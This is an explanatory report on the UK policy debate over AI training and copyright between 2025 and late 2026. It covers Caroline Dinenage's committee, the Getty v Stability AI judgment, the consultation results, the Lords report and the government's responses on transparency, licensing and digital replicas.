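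Dinenage called these commitments "a thinly veiled attempt to kick the can down the road". Complete Music Update's *Don't gaslight MPs warns Caroline Dinenage* (2025) reported her view that they missed the main complaint, that developers were using creators' work without permission, payment or any practical redress. The Act does not resolve that complaint, since it does not require any developer to disclose anything. But it did create a legal duty to assess the options, which the two committees had asked for in February and ministers had not promised in March. Bryant acknowledged that some of the government's commitments came directly from requests by Dinenage's committee.

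### Dinenage's speeches of 14 and 22 May

Bryant had given evidence to the committee on 13 May. The next day Dinenage quoted him in the Commons as saying that the best AI is built on premium content, and that "you can't get premium content without paying for premium content". She argued that if he believed this, he should support the Lords amendment. She told MPs that developers were secretly taking copyright works from the internet, and that some were "feigning licensing negotiations" with the owners of those works. She said ministers should therefore immediately require developers to disclose what they trained on and what their web crawlers were doing.

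She did not name any developer in that exchange, so the claim about sham negotiations is hard to assess. It does suggest that timing mattered to her because a developer that already has the works can let talks drag on, while the rights holder cannot know that it has lost its bargaining position.

Bryant replied that he stood by everything he had told the committee, and that putting good data into a model produces good results. Later in the debate, according to Hansard, Dinenage blamed the government for the "panic" in the creative industries, because it had presented the opt-out as a way to grow the AI industry before consulting on it. Bryant said he preferred the term "rights reservation", because the plan had always depended on technical measures that would give rights holders more control.

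On 22 May Dinenage told Kyle that ministers kept calling the law uncertain, when "commercial generative AI training on UK copyright work is illegal in the UK". She feared that talk of uncertainty was an excuse to weaken copyright, and that a later bill would come too late for many of the country's 2.5 million creative workers. Kyle answered that he had not used the word. Hansard records him saying that existing law was "very certain, but it is not fit for purpose" and that all the losses to creators so far had happened under it. He had just told another MP that developers had already used much of the content, usually from other territories.

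Kyle also told MPs in that debate that he no longer believed an opt-out could bring the two sides together, saying "I now accept that that is not the case".

### *Getty Images v Stability AI*

The 1988 Act supports what Dinenage said about training in the UK, because its data mining exception does not cover commercial use. But when she spoke, no British court had applied the Act to the training of a generative model. *Getty Images v Stability AI*, which could have led to such a ruling, went to trial at the High Court in June 2025.

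The picture agency Getty accused the London company Stability of training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty photographs without a licence. Getty could not show that the training had taken place in the UK, and it dropped its claim about the training during the trial. The judgment of 4 November 2025 therefore did not decide whether unlicensed commercial training in Britain is lawful, though Dinenage may well be right on that question.

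The court did rule on offering a model in Britain after training it abroad. UK law restricts importing and dealing in "infringing copies", such as pirated DVDs. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because making the model in Britain would have infringed Getty's copyright. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that the rule could apply to intangible things such as software. But she found that the model was not an infringing copy because it does not store or reproduce Getty's photographs, even though training had involved copying them. Getty won only a limited part of its trade mark claim, over watermarks in some generated pictures. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright point.

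On the High Court's reading, a developer can copy British photographs on American servers and bring the finished model to Britain without the model itself infringing copyright here. This is close to Kyle's description of a law that is certain but does not work. It does not support the exception he had proposed, because allowing developers to copy works in Britain would give creators no new rights over copying elsewhere. The liability that the BPI wanted would address the problem directly. Kidron's disclosure rule would have helped with evidence but not made the foreign copying unlawful.

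### The letter of 28 May and the working group

Six days after the exchange with Kyle, Dinenage wrote about the government's "justification for its proposals on AI and copyright" (*Letter from Dame Caroline Dinenage MP, Committee Chair*, 2025). Kyle wrote to the committee about AI and copyright on 12 June (*Letter from Rt Hon Peter Kyle MP*, 2025), but the official listing does not identify his letter as a reply to hers.

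Ministers were by then planning working groups of AI companies and creative businesses on transparency and technical solutions. Dinenage reminded MPs on 10 June, according to Hansard, that the last government had set up such a group and "the AI companies walked away". That was a partisan account of talks in which the two sides had failed to agree on a code, but her doubt about repeating them was reasonable. She had asked a week earlier whether the companies would take part this time, and Bryant had replied that the government would make sure they did.

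Kyle also wanted a separate cross-party group of MPs and peers to give Parliament "a voice directly into DSIT", according to *Letter from the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), Beyond the Vote's summary of his letter of 6 June. He invited the select committees to send representatives.

Dinenage, Onwurah and Meg Hillier, who chairs the Liaison Committee of select committee chairs, complained about the invitation in a joint letter on 10 June. Beyond the Vote's *Joint letter from the Chairs of the Liaison Committee* (2025) quotes them as calling the communication "haphazard at best". The government had sent the invitations to general committee inboxes on a Friday evening, and by Saturday morning the chairs' acceptance had been assumed in a broadcast. The chairs did not know who could join the group, how much time it would take or what it was supposed to produce.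 The group also had the same title, "AI and copyright", as the work that Dinenage's and Onwurah's committees were already doing together.

The chairs also worried about their independence. Select committee members who joined the group would help ministers make policy and might later have to judge it. In their letter, the chairs asked the government to avoid "even the appearance" of confusion between the two roles.

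Kyle apologised on 19 June, explaining that "in our haste to reassure MPs and peers" the government had failed to discuss the plan with the chairs first, according to Beyond the Vote. DSIT would run the group, with help from the culture department, to keep interested members in touch with ministers. He said it should complement the committees' scrutiny and asked the chairs to help find suitable members. On 25 July another minister, Lord Vallance, told the Lords in an answer published in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that all MPs and peers could express an interest in joining. The government had still not decided who would be on it.

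## After the government dropped its preference for an opt-out, December 2025 to December 2026

The Data (Use and Access) Act gave ministers until December 2025 to report progress on copyright to Parliament. By then Liz Kendall had replaced Kyle as technology secretary. Lisa Nandy, still culture secretary, told Dinenage's committee in September 2025 that the government, which had favoured an opt-out, no longer had a preferred option, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026).

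### The consultation's results

The December progress statement gave only the online results, 88% for option 1 (a licence in every case) and 3% for option 3 (the opt-out). For its full report in March 2026, the UK government also tried to work out which option email respondents preferred. With their responses included, 81% of respondents chose option 1, 10% chose option 0 (leaving the law as it was) and 3% chose option 3. Very few chose option 2, a broad exception with no opt-out. About 1,400 of the 11,520 responses came by email, so the lower figure for option 1 suggests that email respondents backed it far less often than online respondents did, or expressed no clear preference.

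Respondents chose whether to take part, so the figures do not measure public opinion. Most were rights holders or people in the creative industries, and many individuals copied or adapted template answers that organisations had circulated. Officials recorded each of these answers as a separate response. The 81% therefore reflects how strongly creators felt and how well they organised. It also overstates support for a new law, because many who chose option 1 were content with copyright law itself and wanted transparency and easier enforcement. Rogerson had complained a year earlier that the consultation did not offer that combination.

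The opt-out also had little support among developers, who stood to benefit from it. Several told the government that if opting out became easy, the exception would make little difference. OpenAI feared that it would need a legal review before every training run to check for new opt-outs.

### The Lords committee's hearing and report

Kendall and Nandy gave evidence to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 13 January 2026, and Nandy called it "a mistake to start with a preferred model" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2026). Oliver Ilott, the senior AI official in Kendall's department, explained why an opt-out was so hard to design. He said freelancers and small firms would struggle with one that took technical skill to use, but if it were extremely simple, everyone might withdraw their work and developers would gain very little from the exception. He also said that when a blog post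 quotes from a novel, the page's code doesn't identify which paragraph belongs to the novelist, so a crawler can't detect whether the novelist's opt-out applies.

The ministers would not follow Australia in ruling out a new exception. Nandy was firmer about transparency, saying that industry could not introduce requirements by itself and that the government had committed to introducing them. She said the working groups of technology companies and creative businesses had "universally understood" the need for processes backed by legislation.

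The peers published their report on 6 March, after seven hearings with 21 witnesses. They agreed with Dinenage's committee on the main points, opposing an opt-out exception and calling for licences for commercial training and better protection against digital replicas (AI imitations of a real person's voice or likeness). They found only limited evidence that weaker copyright would do much to expand the British AI industry.

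The two committees had different priorities, however. In April 2025 the MPs had asked the government to require licences in all cases. The peers thought copyright law was already sound, but that rights holders could not enforce it because they did not know who had used their works. They therefore called for a law requiring AI developers to disclose their training data in enough detail for rights holders to act on, without placing disproportionate burdens on small British firms. The MPs' position on disclosure was less developed. The joint letter of February 2025 had asked for "practical measures", and Dinenage had argued for immediate disclosure in debates on the data bill.

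The peers also went further on imitation. The MPs had asked for a review of how the law treats copies of a performer's voice or face, while the peers wanted protection against harmful AI outputs "in the style of" a particular creator. That would be difficult to write into law, because copyright protects an artist's work but not their style, human artists have always borrowed styles from each other, and someone would have to decide when an AI imitation becomes harmful.

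The Lords committee gave the government a year to publish a final decision and asked it to promise in the meantime not to introduce an opt-out exception.

### The government's report of 18 March 2026

Twelve days later, the government published the report that the Act required. The report said that a broad exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". The government did not rule out introducing one, and said it would consider other approaches. The previous government's assurance to the committee in 2023 had also left open the possibility of an exception.

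Kendall and Nandy wrote to Dinenage the same day. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Rt Hon Lisa Nandy MP, Secretary of State for Culture* (2026) quotes them as saying "people should be paid fairly for the work that they do". The earlier joint letter was based on this principle, which ministers had not addressed in their reply a year before. They now accepted it but did not propose requiring developers to pay.

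Ministers delayed legislation mainly because they lacked evidence. They did not know how far copyright reform would attract AI investment, or how copyright affected businesses that use AI but do not build it. American courts were still deciding whether fair use covers training, the European Union was reviewing its transparency rules, and Getty was appealing against the High Court's judgment. Companies were signing more licensing deals but published few of the terms.

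These are fair reasons for not rewriting copyright law yet, but weaker ones for delaying disclosure, which the two Commons committees wanted whatever ministers decided about exceptions. Disclosure would help rights holders enforce the existing law while the government waits, at least against copying in Britain. Nandy told the peers in January that transparency required government action, but in March the government proposed only to develop "best practice" with industry, which might inform legislation later.

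Ministers decided that, for the time being, they would not change copyright law for models trained abroad, because developers might delay those models or withdraw them from Britain, where many businesses rely on them. They would also not intervene in the licensing market, apart from piloting the Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace for digitised cultural material. The only copyright change they proposed was to end protection for works that a computer generates without a human author. DLA Piper's *TDM and training AI models* (2026) described the result as a small step closer to clarity, since the government had neither changed the law nor addressed whether AI training was legal.

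The government also announced four strands of further work. Wiggin's *AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries* gives the details:

- **Digital replicas:** a consultation, to open in the summer of 2026, on the harm people suffer when someone copies their likeness without permission.
- **Labelling:** a taskforce on labels for AI-generated content, with an interim report in the autumn.
- **Creator control and transparency:** a review of the ways creators can control their works online, including technical standards and best practice on disclosing training data.
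- **Smaller creators:** a working group on whether the government should help independent and smaller creative organisations license their work.

### The impact assessment and the case for training in Britain

The Intellectual Property Office published, alongside the March report, the assessment of each option that the two Commons committees had asked for. The office did not put a monetary value on the costs or benefits of any option, and it did not recommend one.

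It did describe the likely effects of each option. Leaving the law alone would let the licensing market grow but continue to constrain the training of general-purpose models in Britain. Requiring licences in all cases, including for models trained abroad, could bring creators more money. But if licences cost too much, developers might withhold their best models from Britain, which could slow growth across the economy, including in the creative industries. A broad exception would help AI firms most but could discourage investment in creative work. The effects of an opt-out depended on how many rights holders used it, and on whether it would make any difference while developers could train on the same works abroad.

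The assessment also cited two surveys that show how little creators know about the use of their work. In one, from a musicians' organisation, 99% said developers had scraped their work without consent. In the other, from a collecting society for artists, 22% had identified their work in AI training and 63% were unsure. The second result is more plausible, because most developers do not disclose enough for creators to check.

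The technology sector's main argument was that strict British rules would drive AI training abroad. In its response to the Lords report, the trade body techUK (2026) argued that this would send jobs and demand for data centres to other countries and leave Britain as a market for models built elsewhere. It also argued that the report contradicted itself by encouraging "sovereign" AI models under domestic control while making it harder to get the data to train them.

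The Intellectual Property Office knew of no frontier model (one of the most advanced general-purpose models) trained in a British data centre. This fits techUK's argument but does not prove it, because energy costs, computing power and support for start-ups also affect where companies train. The government concluded that even an exception with an opt-out might not change where many developers train, since large companies could carry on training in the United States.

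The argument is more convincing for small British firms. Many of them fine-tune existing models, training them further on a smaller, specialised set of data. The government thought these firms were less able to manage the cost and legal risk of doing this abroad, so British copyright law affects them more than the largest developers. But specialised data is often not freely available online, and a firm may have to buy it even if the law includes an exception.

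### Dinenage on licensing and transparency

The government published its reply to the Lords report in May. According to *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026), from SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the government confirmed that developers need licences under current law. Dinenage had pressed Kyle on that point a year earlier. But the government did not commit to a statutory transparency duty, which it feared could be costly for small companies or push training overseas. Baroness Keeley, the Lords committee's chair, responded that voluntary best practice would not be enough and that "only a mandatory framework" would create a level playing field.

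In a September interview with the authors' collecting society ALCS, *Dame Caroline Dinenage MP* (2026), Dinenage said the government's change of course felt like "going all the way back to the beginning" and that "we are no further forward than we were two years ago". That is true of the law, but the government no longer wanted to introduce an opt-out, which the committee had spent much of 2025 arguing against. The committee's complaint since 2024 that a standstill favours developers still applied.

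She called early licensing deals between rights holders and AI companies encouraging, but said that without regulation the industry had been left to sort out the problem itself. The evidence on who benefits is mixed. The Independent Publishers' Guild told the government that 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were discussing it. The Association of Independent Music said that very few small developers had approached independent labels, and the Creators' Rights Alliance said that few deals had benefited individual creators. In January, Nandy told the peers that many deals had worked well for bigger players but not necessarily for smaller ones.

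Dinenage favoured collective licensing through bodies like ALCS, which she called the best way to make sure that smaller rights holders "don't get swallowed up". ALCS published the interview and would benefit from more collective licensing, but her argument holds regardless of that interest. An individual novelist has little bargaining power against a large AI company, which has little reason to negotiate with novelists one at a time.

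Ilott had told the peers about a proposal in India under which AI companies would pay a fixed royalty and rights holders could not opt out. This would guarantee some payment, but it would not meet Dinenage's demand that creators also control how others use their work. A voluntary scheme would give them that control, but it would work only if developers joined. According to Rogerson, they had not joined the newspapers' scheme.

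On transparency, Dinenage said that creators could not trust AI companies without knowing what they used and how. She said the government had a role in "convening the tech sector and rightsholder groups" to discuss what measures should be in place, although in June 2025 she had doubted the value of such talks. This was a much softer demand than her call in May 2025 for ministers to require disclosure immediately, and softer than the statutory duty that the peers wanted, but she did not say she had given up on legislation.

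### New departments and an unclear lead

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and reorganised the departments that deal with AI. Nandy's department became the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and Dinenage's committee changed its name to match. Burnham combined science and business in a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

Burnham also gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at Cabinet meetings. World IP Review's *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK’s first Cabinet-level AI Minister* pointed out that the announcement did not mention intellectual property. Narayan had spoken for the government on the subject as recently as May. In August, *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI* (Keeley, 2026) urged the new prime minister to protect musicians.

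Narayan's position showed how the work had spread across government. Chi Onwurah's letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), addressed him at both the Cabinet Office and the business department. Later that month Narayan (2026) wrote from the Cabinet Office about AI regulation without mentioning copyright.

The business department was handling at least part of the subject. Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, asked Parliament for a statutory duty on developers to disclose the copyright works they train on. It passed 10,000 signatures, which obliges the government to respond, and the business department replied on 27 August that it was still considering whether such a duty was appropriate. If that department does lead on AI and copyright, Dinenage's committee will be pressing a department it does not formally scrutinise, as it had to with DSIT.

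### The letter of 13 October 2026

Dinenage asked about this in a letter to Ian Murray, the minister for creative industries, media and online safety. The letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), contains six questions:

1. Where does ministerial responsibility for AI and copyright now sit?
2. What is the department doing to make sure that the government's AI strategy reflects copyright and the interests of creators?
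3. When will the consultation on digital replicas open?
4. How far has the government got in setting up the labelling taskforce, and does it still expect an interim report in the autumn?
5. What is it doing to support collective licensing, including for smaller and independent creators?
6. When will it publish its review of how creators can control their works online?

Four of the six questions concern work the government had promised in March. The letter is a request for dates and names, which suits a committee trying to hold a new minister to an existing programme, but it puts less pressure on the government to decide what the law should be. It does not repeat the committee's demand for licences in all cases or call for a law on transparency.

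Dinenage asked for a reply by 30 October. News coverage up to early December mentioned none, though Murray may have answered without attracting attention.

### The four strands in early December 2026

The same coverage reported no published proposals from any of the four strands. In August the government had said it was still setting up the working group for smaller creators. It was also consulting creators, developers and technical experts for the review of creator control, but had given no date for publishing the review.

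SCL reported in May that the government had set up the labelling taskforce, but in October Dinenage was still asking what progress ministers had made in establishing it. The taskforce's interim report was due in the autumn.

The consultation on digital replicas had missed its summer date, and performers were losing patience. Equity (2026) had earlier called for "personality rights" after Nandy promised to tackle abusive and non-consensual images. On 30 November the union released an open letter to Nandy, whose signatories included Judi Dench, Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet and Ian McKellen (Euronews: *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government*, 2026). The signatories wanted everyone, including politicians and the general public, to be able to object to unauthorised AI replicas of themselves. The rights would cover a person's appearance, voice, mannerisms and movement,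 according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026).

The letter said there were currently "no protections in place". That overstates the gap, because the government's March report found that some legal protections exist but do not cover every replica made without consent. The government had agreed to consider a new right, but respondents to its consultation had disagreed about its form and whom it should protect. A right for everyone would cover more of the harm than one for performers alone, but it would need clearer limits, since a politician could otherwise use it against satire.
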